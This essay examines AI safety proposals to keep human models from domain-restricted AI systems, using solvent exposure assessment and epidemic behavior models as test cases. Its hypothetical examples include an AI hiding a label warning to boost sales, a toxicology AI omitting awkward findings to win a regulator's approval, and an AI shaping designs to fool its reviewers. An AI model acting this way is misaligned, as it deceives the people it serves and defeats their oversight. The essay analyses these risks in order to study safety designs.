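# Aggregate behavioral statistics and models of human minds in proposals to restrict AI

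## What the proposals would keep from an AI, and why

A domain-restricted AI is one that its developers limit to certain subjects, such as chemistry or engineering, for safety reasons. AI safety researchers have proposed several such systems that would be extremely good at science but know little or nothing about people. To trick its operators, an AI needs some idea of what they notice, what they believe and how they react. A human model is whatever inside a system lets it predict people. The researchers argue that a system without one would be a poor manipulator, even if its training had gone wrong in other ways.

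A lot of science, though, depends on facts about people. Although a protein folds the same way whoever is watching, the harm a household chemical does depends on who uses it, for how long, and what they have on their hands.

Take an AI that does nothing but toxicology. A regulator wants to know whether a new paint-stripping solvent is safe to sell for home use. From chemistry and animal studies the AI can work out how fast the liquid evaporates and how much vapor damages a liver. Neither of those gives the dose. In the simplest model of indoor air, the vapor in a room settles at a concentration

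C = E / Q

where E is the mass of solvent evaporating per hour and Q is the volume of fresh air coming in per hour. Say 50 grams evaporate each hour. With the windows shut, perhaps 25 cubic meters of fresh air leak in, and the concentration settles at 2,000 milligrams per cubic meter. With a window open and 250 cubic meters coming in, it settles at 200. A factor of ten hangs on one small habit, before anyone has asked how long people work or whether they wear gloves. Toxicologists call the job of estimating how much of a substance reaches people exposure assessment, and nobody can do it without knowing what people do. So the AI needs at least one fact of this sort: four in ten home users keep the windows shut.

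Whether that fact already amounts to a human model depends on which proposal one reads, and sometimes on which sentence of it.

### What an AI might know about solvent users

An aggregate behavioral statistic describes what a group does without naming or tracking any one person, for example "four in ten people keep the windows shut when using a solvent." An individual-level record follows one person, such as a diary in which a man noted every evening he spent stripping his staircase. A cognitive model explains behavior by what people believe, want, notice or reason, for example that they don't bother with the window because they judge a solvent by its smell and this one barely smells. Response data record how behavior changed after an intervention, for example that the share of closed windows fell from four in ten to three in ten after the manufacturer moved the warning to the front of the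 can.

The proposals are meant to prevent manipulation and deception, but neither word has an agreed definition. The choice of definition matters because it affects whether the acts to be prevented require a good deal of knowledge about people or hardly any.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts existing accounts of manipulation along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Incentive is whether changing people's behavior or beliefs raises the reward the system gets in training. Intent is whether the system acts as if it were planning how its behavior will serve an objective. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them, and harm has its ordinary meaning. Carroll and colleagues don't settle on a single definition, because nobody agrees on how to measure intent in a machine and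 deciding what counts as harmful influence quickly becomes a political argument. They think manipulation probably requires covertness, since influence that a person knows about is persuasion if they assent to it and coercion if they don't.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) focuses on actions that subvert people's rational deliberation in a non-transparent way, to the advantage of the AI, its designers or a third party. It treats covertness as a common feature of manipulation but not a strictly necessary one, because philosophers have offered counterexamples. The common ground is roughly that manipulation steers someone's choices by bypassing or exploiting their judgment, usually without their awareness.

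In the solvent example, a label that reads "Vapor harms the liver, open a window" is persuasion. Suppose instead that an AI rewarded for sales has learned one aggregate behavioral statistic, that most buyers stop reading after two lines, and so puts the liver warning on line five. That is manipulation on nearly any account.

Deception splits the definitions more sharply. Carroll and colleagues report broad agreement that it involves an intention: the deceiver means the other party to believe something that the deceiver takes to be false. They count it as a special case of manipulation, which can also work through the truth. (Someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane can simply list recent crashes, all of them real.) Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, drop the intention and borrow from the study of animal signals instead. On their definition a system sends a signal,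 and a receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if

- the action brings the system an actual or potential gain,
- the action is a reasonable response to the belief, and
- the belief is out of line with the system's own.

A moth with eyespots on its wings counts as a deceiver in the biological sense this definition draws on, even though it has no model of a bird's mind. An earlier survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2023), reaches a similar conclusion from a list of cases. It defines deception as systematically producing false beliefs as a means to something other than the truth, and grants that only some cases are best explained by the system representing what the user believes.

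A toxicology AI rewarded in training whenever the regulator approved its reports might drift into omitting awkward findings, even without any representation of the regulator's thinking. Removing its model of human minds wouldn't stop that. It should, however, hamper planned deception, in which the system works out in advance what someone will believe and do. Chen and colleagues list perceiving the world and planning among the capabilities that AI deception requires, so they evidently have more in mind than eyespots. But the case for withholding human models is strongest against systems that plan their deception.

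### A cap on detail

The mildest wording comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on controlling advanced AI. He borrows the term "genie" from the philosopher Nick Bostrom for an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for a user. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes a genie that avoids modeling minds "in more detail than some whitelisted class of models." The name recalls behaviorism, the school of psychology that described what people do without describing their inner states. Such a genie could still be extremely good at working with materials and machines, and the hope is that this would be enough for some very important tasks.

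This proposal limits how detailed the genie's models of human minds can be, and it allows a class of human models from the start. The genie must also reliably detect whenever it is modeling a human, including when it models something else that humans partly affect, such as the air in a kitchen where someone is stripping a chair with solvent. It would have to notice that its air-flow problem included a person and hand that part to one of the allowed models. Nothing in the wording suggests that a statistic such as "four in ten" would fail to qualify as an allowed model.

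The allowed models must not be sapient. One worry is that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person would itself be someone who can suffer. Under Arbital's proposal, the genie might get a richer model of what its own programmers intend, "but still not one good enough to psychologically manipulate the programmers." This condition limits what a model can do, while the cap on detail limits what it contains. The two limits needn't coincide, as the example of the label with its warning on line five shows.

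In a second version of the genie, the developers know every algorithm it runs, and human monitors approve each new subject before the system may model it. Yudkowsky noted that if the system tries to open a new human-related subject every second, someone has to check each one by hand. A toxicology AI that encountered one new household product a day would give its monitors less to check, but each product would involve different human habits.

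### The transit system and the independent audit

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) defines human models more broadly. Its definition includes models that learn human values from expressions of them, such as stated preferences, approval and observed behavior, and models of "other aspects of human cognition or behaviour". Read literally, this definition includes a model grounded in a record of how people handle solvents, because that record is observed behavior.

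Their main argument, however, is narrower. It considers an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers aren't sure they have made it safe, so they run it in a sandbox on data from a fake city, then from stranger fake cities. The designs look sensible and come with metrics and supporting arguments. The developers must then decide whether to run the AI on the real city and start digging.

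Kumar and Garrabrant argue that how far people can trust a plan that looks good depends on whether the AI that produced it models humans. They separate what people want on reflection from the procedures people use to judge whether they are getting it, such as approving a plan that looks good in the time available. An AI with a good model of those procedures can produce plans that fit them, so developers have to worry that a plan looks good without being good. An AI without such a model, if asked to design a transit system, can work only from what it knows about transit, so a plan that looks good is better evidence that the plan is good.

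Bayes' rule shows how large the difference could be. Suppose half of all candidate designs are good, and reviewers approve 90 percent of the good ones. If they also approve 10 percent of the bad ones, an approved design has a 90 percent chance of being good. If the system learns what reviewers like, and they then approve 80 percent of the bad designs, that chance falls to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 percent. This is barely higher than the 50 percent chance before review, even though the reviewers are as careful as before.

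Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as a loss of independence. Human modeling raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the human judgment that audits them. (Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.) They compare the system to a student who studies past tests instead of the material. As the student's score rises, it becomes a worse measure of how well they know the material. Kumar and Garrabrant also admit that the problem exists without human models. Developers who reject odd-looking designs and tinker until the oddities disappear are also selecting for designs that fool them, but they do so over a few rounds of debugging, while a system with a human model can do so at every step of its search.

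The audit argument is good, but it gives surprisingly little reason to withhold the closed-window rate. An audit depends on the auditors' judgment, and knowing how many home users open a window doesn't help an AI slip a report past a toxicologist at the regulator. A statistic about which sections of a report toxicologists skip would help a great deal. The argument is a reason to withhold knowledge of how people evaluate things, above all the people doing the checking, whether that knowledge is a deep theory or a single percentage.

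### "Very close to human manipulation"

Kumar and Garrabrant's second argument in the same essay is about an AI whose theory is sound but whose implementation has bugs. They would prefer such a system's knowledge to have little to do with human preferences, because misbehavior that depends on those preferences is likely to be worse. In their toy example, a flipped sign makes a system maximize the opposite of its goal, which does less damage if the goal was about puzzles than if it was about human welfare.

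One reason given for keeping psychological models from an AI is the risk of manipulation. A good model would tell the system what mistakes people might make, what loopholes they might overlook and how they might respond to it, which would make hacking, hiding and misleading easier. The proposal also warns that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space", so a small error in building a system that models people could produce one that manipulates them.

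*HumanLLM* (2026) gives some idea of how close simulating people is to manipulating them. The project aims to make language models imitate human cognitive patterns, including biases, for role-play and social research, and it explicitly models authority bias, reciprocity, conformity and obedience. Its ethics statement advises against using the resulting models for automated negotiation, political messaging or customer manipulation. The paper doesn't show a model built for simulation becoming manipulative by accident, but the mechanisms a social scientist would want to simulate are largely the ones a con artist would want to exploit. Aggregate statistics such as the closed-window rate are not among those mechanisms.

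Kumar and Garrabrant's essay raises two further concerns, that a model of humans might itself be able to suffer and that it might produce parts that pursue goals. Both depend on the model resembling a human, so neither applies to a percentage.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that nobody can keep all information about people from an AI. Even tasks that look independent of people "leak at least a little information about their origins in human motivations." A transit system is for passengers, so stating the problem already involves people, and puzzles carry traces of whoever designed them. They still recommend an early choice between modeling humans very well and not modeling them at all, a choice they call a configuration bit. But if every task leaks a little information, "not at all" has to mean "below some amount", and they don't specify the amount.

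### STEM AI

Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, turned the idea into something closer to a training plan, called STEM AI, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools (methods for inspecting the inside of a neural network) to check that it isn't reasoning about anything outside its sandbox.

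Hubinger describes what to avoid in two ways, a page apart. He first explains the benefit of STEM AI, saying it couldn't trick people nearly as much as a model that "possessed complex models of human behavior." A simple model of human behavior would be acceptable under that wording, or at least isn't the target. When he discusses the drawbacks, he says STEM AI could not help align other AI systems, because its safety comes from "not modeling or thinking about humans in any way." This stricter wording would rule out the toxicology AI even for reading the word "user."

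The strict phrase may just be emphasis. Hubinger was making a point about alignment research and presumably wasn't thinking about household solvents. His examples of suitable problems, protein folding and nanotechnology, involve no human behavior. But he also hopes that STEM AI would cure major illnesses, and whether a drug cures anyone depends partly on whether patients take it. The proposal depends heavily on the word "abstract", and much applied science isn't abstract in the required sense.

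### How much is too much

In February 2021 Scott Garrabrant, also of MIRI, and Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, recorded a conversation to find out where they disagreed about this. Shah thought the yes-or-no question would lead them to say false things, so he proposed a scale from 0 to 10 for how much a system models people. He claimed that a system's place on the scale depends mostly on its task. Designing a sales campaign takes far more knowledge of people than doing physics. The toxicology AI would rank somewhat above a system that does physics and far below one that designs sales campaigns.

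Garrabrant got Shah to concede that training matters as well. Developers can grade an AI only on results, such as whether its predicted vapor concentration matched the measured one, or they can have people grade its reasoning too. Graders who judge reasoning pass on a lot of information about how people think. Shah guessed, with a number he said he had made up, that this might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, while adding perhaps 1 percent to a marketing system. For the toxicology AI, this could easily matter more than anything in the solvent surveys. A panel of toxicologists marking its arguments every week would teach it what toxicologists find convincing, and that knowledge is the danger described in the audit argument.

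As a rough picture of what an inspector might look for, Garrabrant offered mutual information between the system and human behavior. Write S for the system's internals and P for what people do. Then

I(S; P) = H(P) − H(P | S)

where H(P) is the uncertainty about people's behavior, in bits, and H(P | S) is the uncertainty that remains after a look inside the system. Suppose an inspector thinks it equally likely that four in ten or seven in ten users keep the windows shut. That is one bit of uncertainty. The inspector finds the correct figure stored in the AI, the uncertainty drops to zero, and the mutual information is one bit.

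Donald Hobson, who joined the discussion from the audience, objected that this sets the bar too low. It is easy to see why. People open windows more readily when a solvent stinks, so even the evaporation rate, a plain fact of chemistry, carries some information about what people do. By this measure almost any system that knows anything about the world models humans. Hobson suggested conditioning on physics and other background facts about the universe. With B for the background, the quantity becomes

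I(S; P | B) = H(P | B) − H(P | S, B)

which counts only what the system reveals about people beyond what the background already gives away. The evaporation rate is part of B, so it now adds nothing.

With the repair, the chemistry no longer counts, but the closed-window rate still does, because physics can't predict how many people open a window. A percentage rounded to a whole number carries at most about 6.7 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 101 possible values), while a thousand diaries with one yes-or-no entry a day for a year could carry up to 365,000. The measure therefore distinguishes small amounts of information from large ones, which suits Shah's scale, but it doesn't account for how useful the information is. The few bits that show an AI where buyers stop reading a label are more useful for manipulation than a year of data on other people's window habits.

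Garrabrant agreed that mutual information shouldn't be the official test. Nobody can compute it for a large network, and he thought the right concept, some logical counterpart of mutual information, hadn't been invented yet. He wanted a check for thinking about humans that would resemble a fairness check on a credit-scoring system, but work much better. In the fairness check, developers test whether they can recover an applicant's race from the network's last layer, then train the network until they can't.

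### Why Garrabrant would draw the line so wide

By the time of this conversation, Garrabrant's main reason for avoiding human models was that an overseer can't tell legitimate modeling from manipulation. Previously, it had been that a system that models people might slip into manipulating them. He thought that with twenty years of hard work on transparency, people might learn to distinguish an AI thinking about physics from an AI thinking about humans. But he saw no hope of distinguishing an AI that models humans for a legitimate purpose from one that models them in order to manipulate them. If inspectors can tell only whether an AI is thinking about physics or about people, the rule has to forbid all human modeling, including the innocent kind.

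This argument is about enforcement, and it treats the solvent case quite differently from the audit argument. The figure "four in ten" need not be dangerous in itself. But if an AI is allowed to think about solvent users, an inspector who finds human-related activity in the network can no longer treat it as a warning sign, because the activity could have a permitted explanation.

The developers may be able to avoid part of this problem by giving the AI Q, the air flow, as a bare distribution of numbers, with no hint that it depends on people and windows. By Hobson's measure, the AI would still have a few bits of information about human behavior, but it would need to think only about air. So an AI can have information about people without needing to think about them, at least for a problem this simple. It is less clear whether this would hold once the AI has to explain why the numbers vary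 with the seasons.

Shah was more optimistic about oversight in general, though he agreed that supervision gets harder as a task gets closer to manipulation. He also doubted that keeping an AI ignorant of humans would protect anyone for long. A system somewhat smarter than humans might well be safer for not knowing about them, but a vastly smarter one, if it had goals of its own, would have reason to study the world, including people, and could learn quickly. Garrabrant didn't dispute this and said he wouldn't want to rely on such systems forever.

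### What it costs

Shah had already written a longer objection in reply to the 2019 essay. Shah argued that each bit of information about what people want halves the space of things an AI could do or aim for, and that the most useful systems are the ones that get the most bits and interpret them correctly. But a system with that many bits understands humans very well, so it has a human model even if nobody intended it to. Withholding the bits limits performance, and Shah thought developers could accept that limit only in unusual circumstances, such as very strong global coordination or a single developer far ahead of everyone else. A skeptical commenter on Arbital's page makes a similar point about the genie, that people would be unlikely to give up so much usefulness for safety. The commenter adds that if an AI is under control only until it starts thinking about people, something is already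 deeply wrong with it.

Shah's bits concern what people want, while the closed-window rate concerns what they do. Still, lacking that rate limits the toxicology AI in a similar, if cruder, way. Without usage figures, it can work out how poisonous the solvent is but not whether anyone will be poisoned.

One well-known proposal avoids the drawbacks of withholding knowledge by restricting an AI's goals and actions instead. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, affordances (scope to act on the world) and goals that it pursues. Their "Scientist AI" keeps the intelligence, with a world model that generates causal theories to explain data and an inference machine that estimates the probability of an answer given a question. It has no goals, and its only action is to output probabilities. They also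 discuss narrow, domain-restricted systems as another way to limit risk, but their main design does not require gaps in the AI's knowledge.

A Scientist AI may legitimately study people. Bengio and colleagues write that a system can model agents, including humans, without being an agent itself, and they want it to explain human behavior scientifically instead of imitating it. *AI Safety* (2026), which builds the design into a wider safety architecture, also warns against imitating human biases and drives. A Scientist AI could have the closed-window rate, the diaries and the theory about smell as well, but it shouldn't acquire any drives of its own, human or otherwise.

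The danger then is that people will misuse what the AI knows. Bengio and colleagues say that someone could ask a Scientist AI for tailored propaganda or a model of voter behavior, or could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and then doing it. They propose that a second copy estimate the probability of harm and block the answer if that probability is too high, and they also call for laws and treaties. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a newer statement of the design, offers a formal argument that agency won't arise inside the predictor, but says this doesn't rule out someone using the predictor as part of an agentic system. Anyone who doubts that the predictor will stay free of goals, or that the blocking will work, still has reason to be concerned about what the AI knows about people.

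### Three readings of "no human models"

The wordings support at least three different rules, and the toxicology AI fares differently under each.

The broadest reading of the proposals, which can be called the information reading, would withhold any information about human behavior. Hubinger's phrase "in any way" suggests this reading, as does the mention of observed behavior in Kumar and Garrabrant's definition, and Garrabrant's later argument about oversight provides a reason for it. The rule would exclude statistics such as "Four in ten keep the windows shut", and therefore exposure assessment too. Every task reveals something about human behavior, so the rule also needs a threshold, but nobody has proposed one.

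On the judgment reading, developers would withhold a model of how people judge and decide. The audit argument supports this reading, which also fits Yudkowsky's cap on the detail of mind models. Developers could give the AI the closed-window rate but not the explanation that people go by smell, or at least not beyond some level of detail. The restriction would fail if an AI with enough of the rates could work out the explanation for itself.

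On the steering reading, the proposals would withhold only a model good enough for an AI to move people where it wants them. This reading matches Yudkowsky's condition about the programmers and Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about manipulation. It also matches Hubinger's milder phrase about complex models if complexity is what makes a model good for steering, but that assumption is doubtful. A rich theory of why people restore old furniture might give an AI no way to influence them, while an AI could use a simple statistic, such as "most buyers stop reading after two lines", to decide where to put the warning.

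## What exposure and epidemiological data say about behavior

The closed-window rate of four in ten is made up. Toxicologists get real figures from exposure-factor handbooks, which list the data on bodies and habits needed for risk assessments. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published its first in 1989. *Exploring Global Exposure Factors Resources for Use in Consumer Exposure Assessments* (Zaleski, Egeghy and Hakkinen, 2016) describes the 2011 edition and its counterparts in Europe, Canada, Australia and East Asia. The handbooks include both physical data, such as body weight and breathing rate, and behavioral data, such as hours spent indoors, fish eaten and household products used.

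Some of these numbers have little to do with minds. Total water intake is similar in most countries because bodies need about the same amount, whereas time use and food preferences differ with culture and geography. Product use also depends on habit, but the records are patchy. Some of the most comprehensive surveys of household solvent and paint use date from 1987, and newer surveys are often smaller, so a toxicology AI assessing a new paint stripper might have to rely on data about home decorators from the 1980s.

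### Rates and averages

A typical rate table gives minutes per day by place and age group. Wu, Bennett and colleagues (2011), in *Longitudinal variability of time-location/activity patterns of population at different ages*, had 206 California households recount a weekday and a weekend day every three months for up to a year and a half. Participants spent about 80 percent of their time at home, or 19.2 hours a day. Children slept 669 minutes on average and their parents 542. (More than a third of the parents stayed at home and about half of the older participants had retired, so the 80 percent may be too high for the country as a whole.)

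For each place, Wu and colleagues modeled separately whether people went there on a given day and how long they stayed. The average over everyone is then

average minutes per day = share of days with a visit × minutes on those days

Parents of young children went to a restaurant on 19.7 percent of the recorded days and spent 85 minutes there on those days, which averages about 17 minutes a day across all recorded days.

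Over the course of the study, people spent more time in transit and less time working and shopping, but a table of minutes doesn't explain why. The minutes would be the same if everyone had simply lost interest in shopping. The surveys ran from late 2007 to 2009, and Wu and colleagues mention gas prices and the recession as possible reasons, based on what they already knew about the economy.

### Diaries

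Averages don't show which things happen at the same time, and the dose depends on that. A closed window matters much more while a solvent is in use than it does the day after. Exposure modelers therefore prefer minute-by-minute records of whole days, which the EPA collects in its Consolidated Human Activity Database.

Most of the database consists of single-day diaries, which can't show whether a person lives the same way on other days. Wu and colleagues put their share at 75 percent in 2011, and it is still at least about that high, although the database has grown a lot since then. *The Consolidated Human Activity Database (CHAD) Documentation and User's Guide* (Graham, Isaacs and colleagues, 2019) counts 179,250 diary-days from 23 studies. Of those, 124,517 come from the American Time Use Survey, which interviews each person once about the previous day. Another 9,386 come from a telephone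 survey of the early 1990s, the subject of *The National Human Activity Pattern Survey (NHAPS)*, which the EPA sponsored mainly to supply exposure models and which also took one day from each person. Together the two surveys account for just under 75 percent of the database. The EPA's web page, *Consolidated Human Activity Database (CHAD)*, still listed the 2019–2020 version as the newest in December 2025.

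For each day, the database has a file on the person and a file of events. The person file includes age, weight, education, occupation, income, type of heating, asthma and smoking, along with the weather. The event file gives the start and end of each event, with codes for the activity and the place. Some activity codes are as specific as "Mop" and "Use aerosol cleaner/freshener". One field records whether the windows were open, which is the information the toxicology AI needs, but only one of the 23 studies includes it. That study covers a small group of people in North Carolina and contributes 1,786 days, about 1 percent of the total.

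The data have no fields for beliefs, worries or reasons. The activity code "Think and relax" is about as close as the coding gets to a mental state. One text field keeps up to 100 characters of the original description of an activity, which could include a reason, so developers who wanted to be strict would delete that field.

The coders who produced these files had to understand people. In one of the studies, 38 older North Carolinians described their days in their own words. The coders assumed that "lunch-soup" meant the person was preparing lunch and that "lunch" alone meant the person was eating it. Some participants had copied their last entry, such as dinner, into the hours after bedtime. The coders changed these copies to sleep because they knew how tired people fill in forms. An AI would need this kind of knowledge to do the coding but not to use the finished codes, which is a reason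 to have people or a separate system prepare the data.

### Epidemics with behavior written in advance

Epidemiologists need behavior for much the same reason as toxicologists. In the simplest models of an epidemic, new infections appear at the rate

βSI

where S is the share of the population that can still catch the disease, I is the share that is infectious, and β combines how often people meet with how easily they infect each other. Most models keep contact patterns constant throughout an outbreak, according to *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, and this produces errors of its own.

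Other modelers change β on a schedule, lowering the contact rate to match phone-location data or the dates of past lockdowns. Kitson, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating nationwide coupled disease and fear spread in an agent-based model*, call such behavior exogenous, meaning it enters the model as an input. If β drops by half on March 20, the equations work the same way whether the government closed the bars, people became afraid or a blizzard kept people at home.

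EpiCast, the simulator that Kitson and colleagues started from, contains about 322 million simulated Americans. They live in households that match census data, commute in line with transport statistics and occasionally fly. In the basic version, their responses to an epidemic are either fixed in advance by demographic group or taken from a list of public health measures that the user supplies. EpiCast would score very high as a human model on the mutual-information measure that Garrabrant suggested, far above a one-page theory of why people panic, even though it contains almost no psychology.

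### Caution without belief

People change their behavior during an epidemic without waiting for orders. *Towards a Characterization of Behavior-Disease Models* (2011) separates changes that authorities impose, such as closing schools, from changes that people make themselves because they are concerned. During the influenza pandemic of 1918, people in the United States and the United Kingdom cut their social contacts as cases rose, according to *A scoping review of COVID-19 modelling studies in Belgium 2020-2024*. Economists call it prevalence-elastic behavior when people take more care while a disease is common and relax when it becomes rare.

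The usual way to put this into a model is to multiply the contact rate by

1 / (1 + aI)

where I is again the infectious share and a sets how strongly people respond. Take a = 50. With no infections, contacts stay at their normal level. When 2 percent of people are infectious, contacts fall to half, and at 10 percent they fall to a sixth.

Chukwu, Aldila and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating syphilis transmission among MSM population*, use a version of this rule for men who have sex with men in the United States:

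1 / (1 + a(I + ψL))

In the formula, I stands for early infections and L for late ones, and ψ sets how much the late ones count toward public awareness. Chukwu and colleagues explain that risky contact falls as the *perceived* prevalence of syphilis rises, because men have fewer partners or choose them more carefully. But I and L count actual infections, and the formula has no separate quantity for perceived prevalence.

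A belief has to be able to be wrong. Suppose a health ministry hides three quarters of all cases, so that 2 percent of people are infectious while the public hears of 0.5 percent. Under the simple rule, people still cut their contacts to half, as if they had seen the true figure. The modeler can't even represent the ministry's lie. To do that, the rule needs one more quantity, P, for the prevalence that people believe in:

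1 / (1 + aP)

Adding one variable turns a description of caution into a very small model of minds. With P at 0.5 percent and a at 50, contacts fall only to 80 percent of normal. The model can now be used to estimate the effect of the lie, which a liar would also want to know.

The formula doesn't have to represent caution. Chukwu and colleagues list *a* as a "behavioral or saturation parameter", because modelers use the same curve for saturation, where transmission levels off for reasons that may be unrelated to people's worries. A rule this crude can also predict well. Kitson and colleagues cite a model by Rahmandad and others that only scaled transmission according to prevalence and outperformed most of the models in the US government's COVID-19 forecasting project. A domain-restricted AI may therefore lose less by leaving out beliefs when forecasting an epidemic than one would expect.

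Some modelers add preferences. In game-theoretic models, each simulated person chooses whatever maximizes a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes by how much the person likes them. *Social, mobility and contact networks in shaping health behaviours and infectious disease* (2025) reports the criticism that epidemic models rely too heavily on such rational actors and make too little use of what psychologists and sociologists know about imitation and peer influence.

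### A simulated worker with needs

*Simulating exposure-related behaviors using agent-based models embedded with needs-based artificial intelligence* (Brandon, Dionisio and colleagues, 2018) describes an EPA program called ABMHAP (Agent-Based Model of Human Activity Patterns), which generates diaries for simulated people who act on their needs. Real diaries that cover more than a day are expensive to collect, and people can't report what they never noticed, such as a product that someone else was using nearby.

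A simulated person in ABMHAP has four needs: Rest, Hunger, Income and Travel. Each need has a satiation level n, which runs from 0 (as unsatisfied as possible) to 1 (fully satisfied). Rest and Hunger run down steadily, while Income and Travel drop all at once when it is time to work or commute. As long as n stays above a threshold λ, which Brandon and colleagues set at 0.2, the need has no influence. Once n reaches the threshold, the need gets a weight that grows as n falls:

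W(n) = 1 / (n + ε) if n ≤ λ, and W(n) = 0 if n > λ

The small constant ε only prevents division by zero. The program then scores each available activity by how much of this weight the activity would remove:

score = W(n now) − W(n afterwards)

The model checks each activity's score every simulated minute and starts the activity with the highest positive score. If no score is positive, the person idles. Sleep, meals and commutes can't be interrupted, and only lunch can interrupt work.

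Brandon and colleagues ran the program for one working adult over a week. The worker usually ate breakfast at 8:15, commuted for half an hour and started work at 9:00. The average waking time was 8:00, but they deliberately made it vary widely to see what would happen when needs conflicted. On Monday the worker overslept, and by then both Hunger and Travel were below the threshold. The worker left without eating because commuting scored higher than breakfast. For example, if Hunger stood at 0.19 and both Travel and ε at 0.01, a full breakfast would bring Hunger back to 1, where its weight is zero, and so would score 1 / (0.19 + 0.01) = 5. Commuting would score 1 / (0.01 + 0.01) = 50. The worker also overslept and missed breakfast on Wednesday and Thursday. On Saturday the worker overslept again but had no job to get to, and so ate breakfast late.

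This is a cognitive model, though a tiny one, and the meal schedule determines the worker's hunger. After each meal, the program draws a time for the next one and then calculates how fast satiation must fall to reach the threshold at that time. If breakfast ends at 8:30 and the program has drawn noon for lunch, satiation has to fall by 0.8 in three and a half hours, or about 0.23 an hour. The needs affect behavior independently only when the schedule breaks down, as it did on Monday. What happens then follows from the modelers' decision to make the commute far more urgent than breakfast.

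This psychology came from sources other than the diaries. The idea that needs drive behavior came from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's 1943 theory of motivation, and the scoring method follows a chapter in a book for video game programmers. Brandon and colleagues chose the parameter values only for demonstration and planned to fit them to the EPA's database next. Better data would make the simulated worker's timetable more realistic, but they wouldn't show that people have a satiation level or a threshold.

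ABMHAP also covers only sleeping, eating, commuting and working. It leaves out socializing, childcare and working late. The simulated worker also can't be mistaken about anything. Food is always as filling as the program specifies, so a deceiver would have no false belief to exploit.

Tests of such models tend to check the simulated people's schedules. *Impact of Digital Contact Tracing and Other Nonpharmaceutical Interventions on Pandemic Control* (2026) compares a newer behavior-driven model with a week of recorded activity from real people. Among those who did each activity, the simulated people ate, groomed, and drove to and from work about as many times a day as the real ones, and the counts for other activities differed by no more than two a day. This is a reasonable check for an epidemic model, where it matters who is in which room, but it doesn't test whether the simulated people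 act for the same reasons as real people.

### Models that name beliefs and fears

The Health Belief Model is a theory from social psychology about why people protect themselves, for example by wearing a mask. It points to their confidence that they can do it, how likely they think they are to get ill, how serious they think the illness is, what they see as the benefits and barriers, and cues that prompt them to act. Ryan, Brindal and colleagues (2024), in *A behaviour and disease transmission model*, built the theory into a standard epidemic model. In their equations, people who don't wear a mask take it up at the rate

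ω = ω₁B + ω₂I + ω₃

where B is the share of people who already wear one and I is the infectious share.

Most of the beliefs do not appear as variables in this formula. Ryan and colleagues treat average confidence and perceived benefits as constant and combine them with government advertising in ω₃. They make perceived risk and perceived seriousness proportional to the actual number of infections, and ω₂ covers both. ω₁ is the effect of seeing other people in masks. Barriers are included in a separate rate at which people give up masks. With their values of 0.4, 8 and 0.2 for ω₁, ω₂ and ω₃, and nobody yet wearing a mask, the rate of uptake is 0.2 when there is no disease and 0.6 when 5 percent of people are infectious.

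The model also explicitly assumes that everyone without a mask always knows the exact prevalence, so the lying health ministry would have no effect here either. Although the theory is about beliefs, the equations contain only infections, masks and constants. Nobody could tell from ω₃ whether people trust masks or have seen a lot of posters.

Ryan and colleagues describe an earlier model by Durham and Casman that was based more closely on real beliefs. It used survey answers about the threat of SARS and the value of masks to determine when each simulated person would put one on. Such grounding is rare. In a review of 42 papers on agent-based epidemic models with human behavior, only five explicitly mentioned a theory from behavioral science.

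Kitson and colleagues modeled the spread of fear among the 322 million simulated people in EpiCast. Each person is either neutral or fearful, and fearful people may stay at home or take precautions such as wearing masks. People catch fear from those who are visibly ill or already afraid, and calm people who have recovered can talk them out of it. The program also places broadcasters wherever the simulated population includes someone who works in publishing or broadcasting. A broadcaster starts spreading fear when enough of its employees are afraid. It goes quiet or starts calming people down when local infections fall far enough below their level when it began spreading fear. With broadcasters and strong reactions to fear, the epidemic generally came in several waves. When fear spread only from person to person, several waves occurred only within a narrow range of settings.

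In this model, people's mental states do not have to match the facts. A town with hardly any cases can be terrified because the people at the local station are terrified. The model also includes a parameter for influence, which is the chance that a broadcast changes a listener's state. But the simulated people are not afraid that anything in particular will happen, and the modelers set the size of the effect.

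O'Gara, Kasman and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive behaviour during epidemics*, object that people in such models passively catch their neighbors' behavior. In their alternative, each person has a "fear belief", the probability of hiding after exposure to fear, and gradually moves it toward their contacts' average. In one run, most people started near zero and a few much higher. The average rose from about 0.05 to 0.1, and the epidemic was smaller than with simple contagion. In another, the average also started at about 0.05, but about 50 of the 1,000 simulated people had fear beliefs near zero and changed them very slowly. The average fell to about 0.01, and the epidemic was larger.

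A "belief" here is only a readiness to do something. Even so, someone who wanted fewer people to isolate might conclude from the second run that they should look for the few people who are stubborn and unafraid. It's unclear whether that would work, since O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that empirical studies are sparse and haven't settled which of these mechanisms resembles real behavior.

### Unread labels and tested warnings

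Much simpler data could be more useful to a manipulator than any of these models. Suppose a survey finds that seven in ten home users think a solvent is safe if it barely smells. Like the closed-window rate, this is a short aggregate behavioral statistic, but it measures the gap between what people think and what is true, the gap between I and P in the epidemic example, rather than only what people do. An AI rewarded for keeping complaints down could exploit that gap by recommending an odorless version of the solvent that is just as toxic.

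Figures on unread labels are similar, because they show where people aren't looking. Ordinary diaries are a poor source for them, since someone who missed a warning can't report having missed it. A researcher has to compare what people say with what was in front of them. The EPA's database does this in a small way by flagging diaries that look careless, such as those with hardly any sleep or with a long trip to work and a very short one home. Those flags show the mistakes people make when filling in forms, but they wouldn't help anyone sell solvent.

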